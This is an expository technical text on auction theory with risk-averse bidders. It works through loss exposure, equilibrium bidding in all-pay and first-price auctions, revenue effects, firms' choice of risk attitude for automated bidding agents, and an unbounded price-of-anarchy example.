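This matters to a seller choosing β. The 2026 paper proves that with risk-neutral bidders whose values are linked in a suitable way, revenue is highest at β = 1. In the worked example, the bidder with C = 2.25 pays on average 0.6 at β = 0, 0.8 at β = 0.5, and almost 0.87 just below β = 2/3. Beyond that she stays out and pays nothing.

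### What a sure loser pays

The opt-out condition depends on how much a bidder pays when she loses, which varies widely across auction formats even when they raise the same revenue. *The Targeted-Loss Exposure Frontier in Auctions* (Odahara 2026) proposes measuring this by fixing one rival's bid so high that a chosen bidder must lose, having everyone else bid as in the risk-neutral equilibrium, and averaging what the chosen bidder pays.

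The idea comes from penny auctions, in which bidders pay a fee for every bid. In 2012, Japanese police arrested operators of such auctions on suspicion of using automated fake bids to keep real customers from winning while collecting their fees.

Odahara's formulas give the following amounts when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Bidders | First-price | All-pay | Silent war of attrition |
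|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.147 |

With two bidders, a bidder forced to lose an all-pay auction pays 1/6 on average, twice the 1/12 that an ordinary loser pays. The forced loser pays more on average because they may have a high value and a high bid, while ordinary losers mostly have low values and bid little.

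Among formats in which a winner never pays less than a loser, the silent war of attrition leaves bidders most exposed to losses. With two bidders, a forced loser pays no more than a rival with the highest possible value would pay for beating her. Her average payment over her possible values is therefore at most that rival's average payment, which revenue equivalence fixes at the average value of the item, here 1/2. The war of attrition reaches this limit because the winner and loser pay the same amount.

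Without the rule that winners pay at least as much as losers, a bidder's possible loss has no limit. In Odahara's example, only losers pay, and with two bidders there is an equilibrium in which a bidder with value 0.9 pays 4.05 if she loses. She loses only one time in ten, so her average payment is 0.405, the same as in the all-pay auction, but a modest loss penalty would make that bid a bad one.

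Odahara describes the measure as a stress test for payments, not a measure of welfare. The bidders are risk-neutral, so the table counts money but not any extra dislike of losing it.

The ranking stays the same when bidders know that the seller may force them to lose. If the seller makes both of two bidders lose with probability 0.1, all-pay bids fall by a tenth and exposure drops from 0.167 to 0.15. In the war of attrition, exposure drops from 0.5 to about 0.33. First-price bids do not change, because a bidder who is forced to lose pays nothing.

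## Equally risk-averse bidders: low values bid less and high values bid more

When every bidder dislikes risk, each faces rivals who have also changed their bids. Fibich and colleagues derived the equilibrium of an all-pay auction in which n bidders have independent values from one distribution and share the same concave utility U. Bidders with low values bid less than risk-neutral bidders would, and bidders with high values bid more. In a first-price auction, risk aversion raises every bid.

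### What one more unit of bid gains and costs

Suppose that all rivals follow the same rule, under which a higher value means a higher bid. Let P(b) be the chance that a bid of b beats all n − 1 of them. A bidder with value v then chooses b to maximise:

- P(b)·U(v − b) + (1 − P(b))·U(−b)

At her best bid, a slight increase gains her as much as it costs:

- P′(b)·[U(v − b) − U(−b)] = P(b)·U′(v − b) + (1 − P(b))·U′(−b)

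On the left, P′(b) is how much her chance of winning rises per extra unit bid, and the bracket is how much more utility she gets from winning than from losing. The right side is the expected utility she loses by bidding the extra unit. If she wins, the unit comes out of her profit and lowers her utility by U′(v − b). If she loses, it adds to her loss and lowers her utility by U′(−b), which is larger because U is concave.

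A risk-neutral bidder has U′ = 1 everywhere, so her condition in an all-pay auction is P′(b)·v = 1. In a first-price auction losers pay nothing, so the condition for a general U becomes P′(b)·U(v − b) = P(b)·U′(v − b).

### First-price bids all rise

The first-price condition depends on the ratio U(x)/U′(x), where x is the profit from winning. The ratio equals x for a risk-neutral bidder and is larger than x for a concave U with U(0) = 0, because the last unit of profit adds less utility than the average unit. A risk-averse bidder therefore gives up profit more readily for a better chance of winning. Wherever her bid is no higher than the risk-neutral bid, it rises faster with her value, so it cannot fall below the risk-neutral bid.

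The standard result comes from Maskin and Riley's *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers* (1984), which compares the first-price auction with a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid their values whatever their attitude to risk, so risk aversion doesn't change the seller's revenue. Maskin and Riley proved that a risk-averse bidder in a first-price auction bids more than she would pay on average when she won a second-price auction. A risk-neutral bidder bids exactly that average, so risk aversion raises bids and revenue in the first-price auction.

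They also consider a seller who insures bidders completely, so that each is equally well off winning or losing. When bidders know what the item is worth to them in money, this seller raises only as much revenue as in a second-price auction. Bidders pay more in a first-price auction because losing leaves them worse off than winning, and full insurance removes that difference.

*Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025) shows that two bidders with uniform values each bid v/(1 + η) when a profit x is worth x^η to them, with η between 0 and 1. If the rival bids a fixed share of her value, a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to her own bid b, so she maximises b·(v − b)^η and, if she wins, makes a profit of η times her bid. A risk-neutral bidder (η = 1) bids half her value, and a bidder with η = 0.5 bids two thirds of it.

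Pease and Whitmeyer extend Maskin and Riley's first-price result, which compares risk-averse bidders with risk-neutral ones, to any two degrees of risk aversion. They find that the more risk-averse group bids at least as much at every value. Bidders' values may be correlated, as long as the joint distribution treats all bidders alike, and a loser may have an alternative whose worth depends on her value. The result covers equilibria in which all bidders use the same increasing bidding rule and a bidder with the lowest value bids the same amount at both degrees of risk aversion.

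It also requires the bidder to know her value. In a second-price auction where she learns only later what the item is worth, Pease and Whitmeyer find instead that more risk-averse bidders bid less, because a higher bid makes a risky win more likely. They do not prove an equilibrium result for the all-pay auction.

### All-pay bids move in both directions

In the all-pay auction, the condition for the best bid relates two averages of the slope of U. The bracket on the left side, divided by v, is the average slope over the range from the losing payoff −b to the winning payoff v − b. The right side is the average of the slopes at just those two payoffs, weighted by the chances of losing and winning.

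A bidder with a low value will almost certainly lose, so her expected marginal utility is close to U′(−b), the steepest slope in the range. Raising her bid hurts her more than it would hurt a risk-neutral bidder, relative to what she might win, so her bid rises more slowly with her value. A bidder with a high value will almost certainly win, so her expected marginal utility is close to U′(v − b), the flattest slope. Paying a little more out of a large profit hurts her little compared with losing both the item and her bid, so her bid rises faster. Fibich and colleagues proved that bids near the bottom of the range are below the risk-neutral level and bids near the top are above it. They note that laboratory bidders show the same pattern.

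At low values, a risk-averse bidder bids less in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction, as a risk-neutral bidder does. At the highest values, she bids more in the all-pay auction, which a risk-neutral bidder never does. She does so because every risk-averse bidder with a value above the lowest is worse off in the all-pay auction.

To prove this, Fibich and colleagues look at how a bidder's expected utility grows with her value. In both formats, the slope is her chance of winning times U′(v − b), which is what one more unit of money is worth to her when she wins. The bidder with the lowest value expects zero in both. Suppose that at some higher value the all-pay auction were at least as good. Since an all-pay loser loses money, the winner would have to bid less and keep more profit to make up for it. An extra unit would then be worth less to her, so her expected utility would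 grow more slowly than in the first-price auction. Any advantage of the all-pay auction would therefore be larger at lower values, all the way down to the lowest. But the advantage there is zero, so the all-pay auction cannot be better at any value.

The bidder with the highest possible value is certain to win in both auctions, so if her utility is lower in the all-pay auction, as it is here, she must pay more there. Her all-pay bid therefore exceeds her first-price bid, which exceeds the risk-neutral bid. At this value, the risk-neutral bid is the same in both formats.

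The preference for the first-price auction holds for any concave U. Péter Eső and Lucy White had proved it in 2004 for bidders who become less risk-averse as they grow richer, though they allowed bidders' values to be linked.

### An example with slight risk aversion

The condition for the best all-pay bid has no general solution, so Fibich and colleagues approximate it for bidders who are only slightly risk-averse. Their example uses two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the utility U(x) = x − εx². The condition then gives the slope of the bidding rule:

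- b′(v) = v·(1 − εv + 2εb) / (1 + 2εb − 2εv²)

With ε = 0 the slope is v and the bid is v²/2, as before. For small ε the slope is about v + ε(2v³ − v²), and adding it up from a value of zero gives:

- b(v) ≈ v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3)

The correction is negative for values below 2/3 and positive above. It is most negative at v = 1/2, where the bidder wins half the time, because with this utility the two averages of the slope of U are equal there. Above that value, the risk-averse bid starts to catch up with the risk-neutral bid. The same method gives a first-price bid of about v/2 + εv²/12, which is above the risk-neutral bid at every positive value. The table uses ε = 0.25.

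| Value | All-pay, risk-neutral | All-pay, risk-averse | First-price, risk-neutral | First-price, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.255 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.329 | 0.400 | 0.413 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.426 | 0.450 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.521 |

Fibich and colleagues found the approximation almost indistinguishable from the exact bids on a graph. The largest error is at the highest value, where the approximation gives a bid of 0.542 and the numerical solution gives 0.551. Risk aversion leads two thirds of bidders to cut their bids by less than 0.003 and the other third to raise theirs by up to 0.05. Only the few bidders with values above about 0.96 bid more in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction.

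At ε = 0.25, a bidder with value 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.108 in the all-pay auction and 0.115 in the first-price auction. For a bidder with value 1, the figures are 0.398 and 0.420.

### Revenue can rise or fall

In this example, risk aversion raises the seller's revenue. Each bidder's average all-pay payment rises by about ε/60, so all-pay revenue rises by about ε/30 from its risk-neutral level of 1/3. With ε = 0.25, this approximation gives 0.342, and the exact figure is 0.344. First-price revenue rises by about ε/24, to 0.345, so the seller earns slightly more from the first-price auction, which the bidders also prefer.

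*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) also finds that bidders with low values bid less and those with high values bid more when utility is profit raised to a power below 1, with losses treated as the mirror image of gains. Its algorithm divides values and bids into 64 steps each and adjusts two bidders' strategies until neither can gain noticeably by changing. All-pay revenue rises as the power falls. This utility is convex over losses, so the bidders are not risk-averse in the sense that Fibich and colleagues assume, which suggests that the pattern holds somewhat beyond their proof.

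All of these gains are for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fibich and colleagues also let the chance that a value is below v be v to the power α. With α = 1 the values are uniform, and a larger α makes high values more common. To a first approximation, revenue then changes by:

- ε·α²(2 − α) / [(1 + α)(2 + α)(2 + 3α)]

This is positive when α is below 2 and negative when α is above 2. The share of bidders who cut their bids is (1 + α)/(2 + α).

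| α | Share of bidders who bid less | Revenue, risk-neutral | Change at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.167 | +0.007 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.333 | +0.008 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.533 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.711 | −0.019 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.837 | −0.041 |

When high values are common, even a bidder with a high value has only a middling chance of winning, and she has to risk a large sum on it. A risk-neutral bidder who wins half the time bids 0.125 when α = 1, but when α = 4 she has a value of 0.84 and bids 0.34. Risk aversion makes her cut this larger bid, and too few bidders are nearly certain to win for their higher bids to make up the lost revenue. First-price revenue has no such turning point, because risk aversion raises every bid.

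Fibich and colleagues also compare the effect of risk aversion with that of small differences between the bidders' value distributions. If those differences are of size ε, revenue differs between formats only in proportion to ε², whereas risk aversion of size ε makes revenue differ in proportion to ε. So when both are small, risk aversion matters more to a seller choosing a format.

### With many bidders, all-pay revenue falls

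Fibich and Gavious (2008), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Large Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders*, study auctions as the number of bidders grows, without assuming that risk aversion is slight. In the first-price auction, the effect of risk aversion shrinks quickly as bidders are added. With the utility x − x²/2 and uniform values, the seller earns 7.7 per cent more from two risk-averse bidders than from two risk-neutral ones, but with six bidders the difference is only 1.1 per cent. Competition pushes bids close to values, so the winner's profit is small, and any smooth utility function is almost linear over a small range.

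In the all-pay auction, the gamble remains however many bidders there are. With a large crowd, only bidders with values close to 1 have a real chance, and competition leaves them with an expected utility of almost zero. A bidder whose chance of winning is P therefore bids the amount b that satisfies:

- P·U(1 − b) + (1 − P)·U(−b) = 0

A risk-neutral bidder with a 50 per cent chance of winning bids 0.5. With the utility x − x²/2 she bids 0.37, because she could still gain or lose a lot. Only a bidder who is practically certain to win bids the risk-neutral amount. Fibich and Gavious calculate that the seller's revenue approaches about 0.74, compared with 1 from risk-neutral bidders. The same equation gives about 0.87 for ε = 0.25.

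Their proof that revenue stays below the risk-neutral limit holds for every smooth, strictly concave utility function and any distribution of values between 0 and 1. It also holds when losers pay only part of their bids. In their example, the limiting revenue falls smoothly from 1 to 0.74 as the share that losers pay rises from zero to the whole bid. A seller who expects many risk-averse bidders therefore earns less by charging the losers.

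Maskin and Riley's work on revenue-maximising auctions supports the same conclusion. Under their assumptions, the optimal rules may penalise losers with low values, but they pay losers with high values and fully insure the bidder with the highest possible value. An all-pay auction, by contrast, charges losers more the higher their values are.

### A penalty on losses alone

The smooth utilities above make losses hurt more and also make large gains less attractive. The kinked utility, with its loss penalty C, only makes losses hurt more, and it gives an exact formula when bidders are equal.

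Suppose a bidder with value v bids as if her value were z, and let P be the chance of winning that goes with z. A unit of bid costs her 1 if she wins and C if she loses, so on average it costs P + C(1 − P). Her expected utility is P·v minus her bid times that average cost. This is the risk-neutral problem again, except that the bid times its average cost takes the place of the bid. The equilibrium bid is therefore:

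- risk-neutral all-pay bid / [P + C(1 − P)]

For two bidders with uniform values and C = 2, the bid is v²/(4 − 2v). A bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.083 instead of the risk-neutral 0.125, and a bidder with value 0.9 bids 0.368 instead of 0.405. A bidder with value 1 still bids 0.5. Nobody bids more than a risk-neutral bidder with the same value would, so the higher bids at the top in the smooth case come from the curvature of U over gains.

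Bidders with this utility are also no worse off in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction. Each has an expected utility of v²/2, the same as a risk-neutral bidder, because lower bids fully compensate for the extra pain of losing money. Only the seller is worse off, as all-pay revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.273 while first-price revenue stays at 0.333.

### The highest value still wins

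In all of these auctions, both all-pay and first-price, the bidders follow the same rule, under which a higher value means a higher bid. The item therefore goes to the bidder who values it most. A bidder with a value of 0.4 may bid less than she would if everyone were risk-neutral, but so do the bidders with lower values, and she wins exactly as often. If welfare is the winner's value, equal risk aversion does not reduce it, whatever the effect on revenue.

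Even though the item always goes to the bidder who values it most, welfare can fall if it counts the losers' dislike of losing money. With C = 2 and two uniform bidders, the bidders' expected utilities sum to 0.333 and expected revenue is 0.273, so all-pay welfare is 0.606 instead of 0.667, a loss of 9 per cent.

Misallocation occurs only when a bidder with a lower value outbids one with a higher value, which happens easily if the high-value bidder is more risk-averse than their rivals. The unlimited welfare loss that Kesselheim and Kodric proved depends on bidders differing in risk aversion in this way.

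## Bidders with different attitudes to risk: who bids higher and who drops out

When two bidders differ only in how much they dislike risk, the more risk-averse one tends to bid higher in both all-pay and first-price auctions. She therefore wins some items that her rival values more. In an all-pay auction with three or more bidders, she may stay out instead.

### Two bidders who know each other's values

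Chen and colleagues study all-pay auctions in which every bidder values the item at the same amount v. Everyone knows v and everyone's utility function, which can be any increasing function. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, for the same reason as with Ana and Ben, so bidders choose their bids partly at random. For each bidder, define K(x) as the chance of winning at which a bid of x is exactly as good as staying out:

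- K(x) = [U(0) − U(−x)] / [U(v − x) − U(−x)]

If the prize is worth v = 100, a risk-neutral bidder needs a chance of winning of at least K(x) = x/100 to bid x, so she needs 50 per cent to bid 50. A bidder with the kinked utility and a loss penalty of C = 2 has K(x) = 2x/(100 + x), so she needs 67 per cent to make the same bid. More risk aversion raises K at every bid between 0 and v.

In the equilibria that Chen and colleagues study, every bidder who takes part has an expected utility of zero, so her chance of winning with a bid of x must equal K(x). With two bidders, that chance is the probability that the rival bids less than x, so each bidder's K determines her rival's bids rather than her own.

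Suppose that Ana and Ben both value the item at 100, that Ana has C = 2 and that Ben is risk-neutral. Ben bids less than x with probability 2x/(100 + x), and his average bid is 38.6. Ana's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100, as they would be if she were also risk-neutral, and average 50. She wins 61 per cent of the time.

Ben bids less than he would against a risk-neutral rival, just low enough that Ana is willing to take part. Since both expect a utility of zero, social welfare equals the seller's revenue, which is 88.6 instead of 100. The item is worth the same to both, so the whole loss comes from Ana's dislike of paying without winning.

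Chen and colleagues say their model also covers the case where one bidder has a higher value than the rest. With Ana's value back at 100 and Ben's at 80, Ana can still guarantee herself 20 by bidding 80, and Ben still expects zero. The next table applies the same reasoning to each combination of penalties. The last column shows the winner's value minus the extra pain of losses.

| Loss penalty | Ana's average bid | Ben's average bid | Chance that Ben wins | Average value of the item to the winner | Social welfare |
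|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 40 | 32 | 40% | 92 | 92 |
| Ben 2, Ana 1 | 30.9 | 32 | 49% | 90.2 | 82.9 |
| Ana 2, Ben 1 | 40 | 25.8 | 32% | 93.5 | 85.8 |
| Both 2 | 30.9 | 25.8 | 41% | 91.7 | 76.7 |

A penalty of 2 lowers the rival's bids, so the bidder who dislikes losses more wins more often than if they were risk-neutral. When that bidder is Ana, the person who values the item more gets it more often than when both bidders are risk-neutral. Welfare still falls in every case if it includes the pain of losing money. In a first-price auction, Ana bids 80 and wins, whatever the penalties.

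### A third bidder makes dropping out possible

With two bidders, neither can drop out entirely, because the other would then bid almost nothing and be easy to outbid. With three, if one drops out, the other two still bid against each other, so the one who dropped out may have no bid worth making.

An example from Chen and colleagues has three bidders who all value the item at 1. Their utility is 1 − e^(−βx), where a larger β means more risk aversion. There is an equilibrium in which all three take part. Their formulas give these averages:

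| Risk aversion β | Average bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21% |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with three active bidders, a bidder's average bid also rises with her own risk aversion and falls with that of her rivals. When she becomes more risk-averse, her two rivals must bid less to keep her in the auction, but each of them would then find it too easy to beat the other unless the more risk-averse bidder bid more. Total bids may rise or fall, but they are sure to fall if she was already sufficiently risk-averse compared with the others.

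If the three bidders have β of 10, 2 and 1, there is no longer an equilibrium in which all three choose from the whole range of bids, because the least risk-averse bidder's probability of bidding below certain amounts would have to exceed one. But there is an equilibrium in which the bidder with β = 10 stays out and the other two bid. If she bid 0.1, she would beat both of them only 3 per cent of the time, and she would need a 63 per cent chance of winning to make the bid worthwhile.

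The most risk-averse bidder does not always drop out, because these auctions have many equilibria. The least risk-averse bidder can be paired with any other bidder, and there is an equilibrium in which only those two compete. The bidder with β = 10 could therefore be active while the one with β = 2 stays out. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the active bidders in an equilibrium all choose from the whole range of bids, replacing one of them with a less risk-averse bidder who had stayed out gives another equilibrium, but the reverse swap may not.

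They suggest this could help explain why women, whom many studies find more risk-averse than men on average, are more reluctant to enter some contests but often do well in academic ones. The model allows for that pattern but does not predict it, because it has so many equilibria.

When values are private, the bidder who drops out may be the one who values the item most, whereas if all bidders value it equally, it does not matter for the allocation who drops out. In *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents*, Parreiras and Rubinchik study bidders with different attitudes to risk whose private values are drawn independently from different distributions. They find that a bidder may bid zero whatever her value, or follow an "all-or-nothing" strategy that jumps from zero to a substantial bid as her value rises. With only two bidders, neither can drop out completely.

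### Private values and a penalty on variance

For two bidders with private values, Klose and Schweinzer found exact bidding rules. Their bidders subtract ν times the variance of profit from its average. If all bidders have the same ν, the slope of the equilibrium bid is:

- b′(v) = v·[1 − νv(1 − 2P)]·P′(v)

P is the bidder's chance of winning, the probability that all her rivals have values below v. Without the penalty, the slope of the bid is v·P′(v). The penalty makes bids rise more slowly when P is below one half and faster when it is above, because variance is highest when winning and losing are equally likely.

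For two bidders who subtract variance, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bid is v²/2 + ν(v⁴/2 − v³/3). Fibich and colleagues derived the same formula, with ε in place of ν, as an approximation for bidders with utility x − εx². The formulas match because a small change to a risk-neutral bidder's best bid hardly affects her average profit, so only the variance matters when ε is small. For bidders who subtract variance, the formula is exact for any ν up to 1/2. With a larger ν, some bidders might prefer to bid either nothing or enough to win for certain. For values up to 100, the limit is 0.005, the strength used earlier to evaluate a bid of 20.

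As with slight risk aversion, bidders with values below 2/3 bid less and the others bid more, and the bidder with the highest value still wins. Klose and Schweinzer also let the worth of the prize be uncertain, and find that this lowers bids and makes bidders with low values stay out.

They then pair a variance-averse bidder with a risk-neutral one and let both know the difference. A variance-averse bidder with value w bids the same as a risk-neutral bidder with value v when:

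- w = v / (1 + νv(1 − v))

Because w is smaller than v for every v between 0 and 1, the variance-averse bidder always outbids a risk-neutral rival with the same value. The table shows their bids for ν = 0.5.

| Value | Both risk-neutral | Both variance-averse | Risk-neutral bidder against a variance-averse one | Variance-averse bidder against a risk-neutral one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
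| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.448 | 0.406 | 0.441 |

A variance-averse bidder with a value of 0.5 bids less than a risk-neutral bidder with the same value when each faces a rival with the same risk attitude, but more when they face each other. The risk-neutral bidder then expects stronger competition and cuts his bid to 0.109, so a higher chance of winning costs the variance-averse bidder less.

The bidder with the higher value no longer always wins. A risk-neutral bidder with value 0.5 loses to any variance-averse bidder with a value above 0.444. Whenever the bidder with the lower value wins, she is the variance-averse one. At ν = 0.5, the strongest aversion the result covers, this happens in only about 4 per cent of auctions. It reduces the average value of the item to the winner by only about 0.15 per cent, because the two values are close in those auctions.

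### Computed equilibria and money profits

For most other utility functions, nobody has solved the equilibrium equations when bidders differ, so Bichler and colleagues compute the equilibria numerically. They use a version of the algorithm in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, with 100 steps for values and bids instead of 64. In each round, the program finds each bidder's best reply to the rival's current strategy and moves the bidder's strategy part of the way towards it, by smaller and smaller amounts. The method isn't guaranteed to converge when bidders differ, but a check at the end measures how much either bidder could still gain by changing strategy.

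Values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A profit of x is again worth x^η, where η is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and less than 1 for a risk-averse one. If a loss hurts exactly as much as a gain of the same size pleases, as in the earlier paper on the algorithm, then η reflects a preference for smaller, surer gains but no special dislike of losing money.

Bichler and colleagues compare the bidders' average profits in money, not their utilities. With η = 0.8, the risk-averse bidder makes more than her risk-neutral rival in both auctions, even though she chooses her bids to maximise utility rather than profit.

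| Average profit in money | Risk-averse bidder (η = 0.8) | Risk-neutral rival | Each of two risk-neutral bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 16.0 | 15.4 | about 16.6 |
| All-pay | 16.5 | 14.6 | about 16.6 |

The risk-neutral rival does worse in both auctions than he would against another risk-neutral bidder, and the difference is larger in the all-pay auction. The risk-averse bidder gives up some profit in the first-price auction and almost none in the all-pay auction.

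The first-price result hardly depends on whether the bidders know each other's attitude to risk. If each wrongly believes the other has the same attitude, the risk-averse bidder bids v/1.8 and the risk-neutral one bids v/2, and their average profits are 16.2 and 15.0 respectively. Bichler and colleagues prove that learning the truth would barely help the risk-neutral bidder. His best reply to a rival who bids a fixed share of her value is still to bid half his own value, but never more than her highest possible bid.

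In this example, a risk-averse bidder who values the item at 91 outbids a risk-neutral one who values it at 100. In the equilibria that Pease and Whitmeyer compare, all bidders' attitudes to risk change together, so the order of the bids stays the same. When only one bidder is more risk-averse, the item in a first-price auction can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

### Choosing a bidding agent's attitude to risk

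If a risk-averse bidder takes profit from a risk-neutral rival, a firm that cares only about money might want its bidding software to act risk-averse. Bichler and colleagues model this as a game in which two firms each choose η for an automated bidding agent, the agents bid the equilibrium strategies for those choices, and the firms collect the average money profit. The next table gives a firm's profit in the all-pay auction.

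| Own agent | Rival's agent: risk-neutral | Rival's agent: η = 0.85 | Rival's agent: η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 16.51 | 15.07 | 13.95 |
| η = 0.95 | 16.65 | 15.14 | 14.03 |
| η = 0.85 | 16.60 | 15.30 | 14.22 |
| η = 0.75 | 16.49 | 15.26 | 14.24 |

An agent with η = 0.95 earns more than a risk-neutral one whatever the rival does. If both firms choose η = 0.75, the most risk-averse setting available, neither gains by switching. Each then earns 14.24, 14 per cent less than the 16.51 each would earn if both agents were risk-neutral. Bichler and colleagues' figures show that the equilibrium choices raise the bidders' payoffs only in the first-price auction, although they write that this happens in both auctions.

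There, the firms do best with agents that like risk and therefore bid less. When both agents have η = 1.25, the highest available setting, each firm earns 18.48 instead of 16.75.

In a first-price auction, committing to an agent that bids less encourages the rival's agent to bid less too, so both firms pay less when they win. In an all-pay auction, an agent that bids aggressively for valuable items discourages a rival with a middling value, as in the variance example above. A firm that uses such an agent gains at its rival's expense, but when both firms do it, they mostly raise each other's costs.

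The computed profits are approximate. Two risk-neutral bidders should earn 16.67 each in either auction, but the grid gives 16.75 in the first-price auction and 16.51 in the all-pay auction. Differences of 0.1 or less are therefore unreliable, and the figures are too imprecise to determine how risk-averse the all-pay agents should be. Based on the same figures, both firms choosing 0.80 is also an equilibrium, as is both choosing 0.85.

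The direction of the result is better supported, because Klose and Schweinzer's formulas lead to the same conclusion without a grid. With values up to 100 and the strongest penalty they allow, a variance-averse agent earns 17.2 against a risk-neutral opponent, while a risk-neutral agent would earn 16.7. Against a variance-averse opponent, the figures are 15.8 and 15.2. Both firms therefore choose variance-averse agents, and each earns 15.8 instead of the 16.7 it would earn if both agents were risk-neutral.

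Once the two agents have the same attitude, they follow the same bidding rule, and the one with the higher value again wins. The firms' choices then change only how much they pay the seller. With η = 0.75 for both, the all-pay seller receives about 38 on average instead of 33, and with η = 1.25 for both, the first-price seller receives about 30.

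## Three bidders and a welfare loss without limit

When two bidders differ only in their dislike of risk, the auction loses little welfare, because the bidder with the lower value wins mainly when the two values are close. But Kesselheim and Kodric proved that with three risk-averse bidders, the price of anarchy of an all-pay auction has no upper limit, because the bidder who almost always values the item most may stay out. Two years earlier, Roughgarden and colleagues had listed the price of anarchy with risk-averse bidders as an open problem.

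The proof is an example. Two rivals nearly always have modest values and bid modestly, but very occasionally one of them has an enormous value and bids very high. The third bidder always has a high value. She could beat the usual bids, but no bid below her value guarantees a win, and she pays even when she loses. If she dislikes losing money strongly enough, the small chance of losing her bid outweighs an almost certain profit. She stays out, and the item goes to a rival who usually values it at less than 1.

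### Putting utilities on one scale

Welfare adds up the bidders' utilities, but a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying a bidder's utility by 1,000 changes none of her choices, so the scale cannot be inferred from her bids in any auction. Suppose one bidder's utility is her profit and another's is 1,000 times his profit. If she values the item at 900 and he values it at 1, welfare is higher when he gets it for free (1,000) than when she does (900).

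Kesselheim and Kodric therefore put all utilities on the common scale described earlier, on which winning for free is worth v to a bidder and winning at a price of v is worth zero. For a concave function U with U(0) = 0, this means multiplying by v/U(v). A bid of b in an all-pay auction then gives her:

- if she wins: v·U(v − b)/U(v)
- if she loses: v·U(−b)/U(v)

She knows her value when she bids, so the multiplier is fixed and does not affect which bid is best. The next table uses U(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and a value of 2, which make the multiplier about 2.31.

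| Outcome | Utility, risk-neutral | Utility, risk-averse | Risk-averse utility plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, pays 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wins, pays 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| Wins, pays 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| Wins, pays 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loses, pays 1 | −1 | −3.97 | −2.97 |

Because U is concave and has the two fixed points, a winner who pays part of her value is at least as well off as a risk-neutral winner, and a loser who pays is at least as badly off as a risk-neutral loser.

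If bidders' utility and the seller's revenue are not measured on a common scale, an auction can seem to lose unlimited welfare even when it always picks the right winner. Zhuang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Price of Anarchy for First Price Auction with Risk-Averse Bidders*, proved this for first-price auctions in which all bidders share one concave utility function, their values come from the same distribution and the seller is risk-neutral. For example, suppose two bidders both value the item at 1, know this, and have utility 1,000·(1 − e^(−x)). Competition drives both bids up to 1. The winner gains nothing and the seller receives 1, so welfare is 1. Giving either bidder the item for free would produce a welfare of 632.

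All of the loss in this example comes from the price, since it makes no difference which bidder wins. On the common scale, the best possible welfare is about 1.12, and the loss almost disappears. Zhuang and colleagues object that the results of Kesselheim and Kodric therefore do not cover every concave utility function. This does limit their guarantees for other auctions, but it makes the all-pay theorem more informative, because the proof of unlimited loss cannot rely on an arbitrary choice of units.

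### Risk aversion at most doubles the best welfare

On the common scale, the best possible welfare for risk-averse bidders is at most twice the highest value. The proof starts with one bidder's contribution to welfare, which is her utility plus her payment p to the seller.

- If she wins and pays at most v, her utility is at most v, because paying something is never better than paying nothing. Her payment is also at most v, so she adds at most 2v.
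- If she wins and pays more than v, her utility is at most v − p. Adding the payment gives at most v.
- If she loses and pays p, her utility is at most −p, so she adds at most zero.

Total welfare is therefore at most twice the winner's value, and so at most twice the highest value. The best possible welfare is at least the highest value, since the seller could give the item for free to the bidder who values it most. Kodric (2017) shortens the argument in her doctoral thesis, *Incentives in Dynamic Markets*, by noting that replacing any payment above the bidder's value with zero can only raise welfare, which leaves one case to check.

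The factor can come arbitrarily close to 2. Suppose a winner's utility stays close to v until her payment has almost reached v, then drops steeply to zero. If she pays slightly less than the amount at which it drops, she is almost as happy as if the item were free, and the seller receives almost v.

This lemma lets the proof compare auctions by the bidders' values, with an error of at most a factor of 2. An unlimited loss must therefore come from giving the item to the wrong bidder or from the pain of payments. In the example, the first is enough to make the loss unlimited.

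### The three bidders

The example depends on a number M, which must be larger than 5 and which the proof lets grow without limit. The two rivals have independent values from the same distribution:

- With probability 1 − (M − 1)/M², a rival's value is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1.
- With probability (M − 1)/M², or roughly 1 in M, it is spread evenly between 1 and M.

Both rivals have the utility 1 − e^(−x), put on the common scale. Kesselheim and Kodric call them mildly risk-averse.

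As M grows, high values become rarer but larger, and the two effects cancel. High values average about M/2 and occur about once in M auctions, so they contribute about 0.5 to a rival's average value. The usual values contribute about 0.75. A rival's average value is therefore close to 1.25 for large M, and never above it.

The third bidder's value is the same in every auction:

- v3 = (1/3)·ln(M/2)

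This grows without limit as M grows, but very slowly. It is 1.3 when M is 100 and 4.4 when M is a million. She has the kinked utility, with a loss penalty of:

- C = 16·v3·M²

Her utility is already on the common scale, because getting the item for free is worth v3 to her and getting it at a price of v3 is worth zero.

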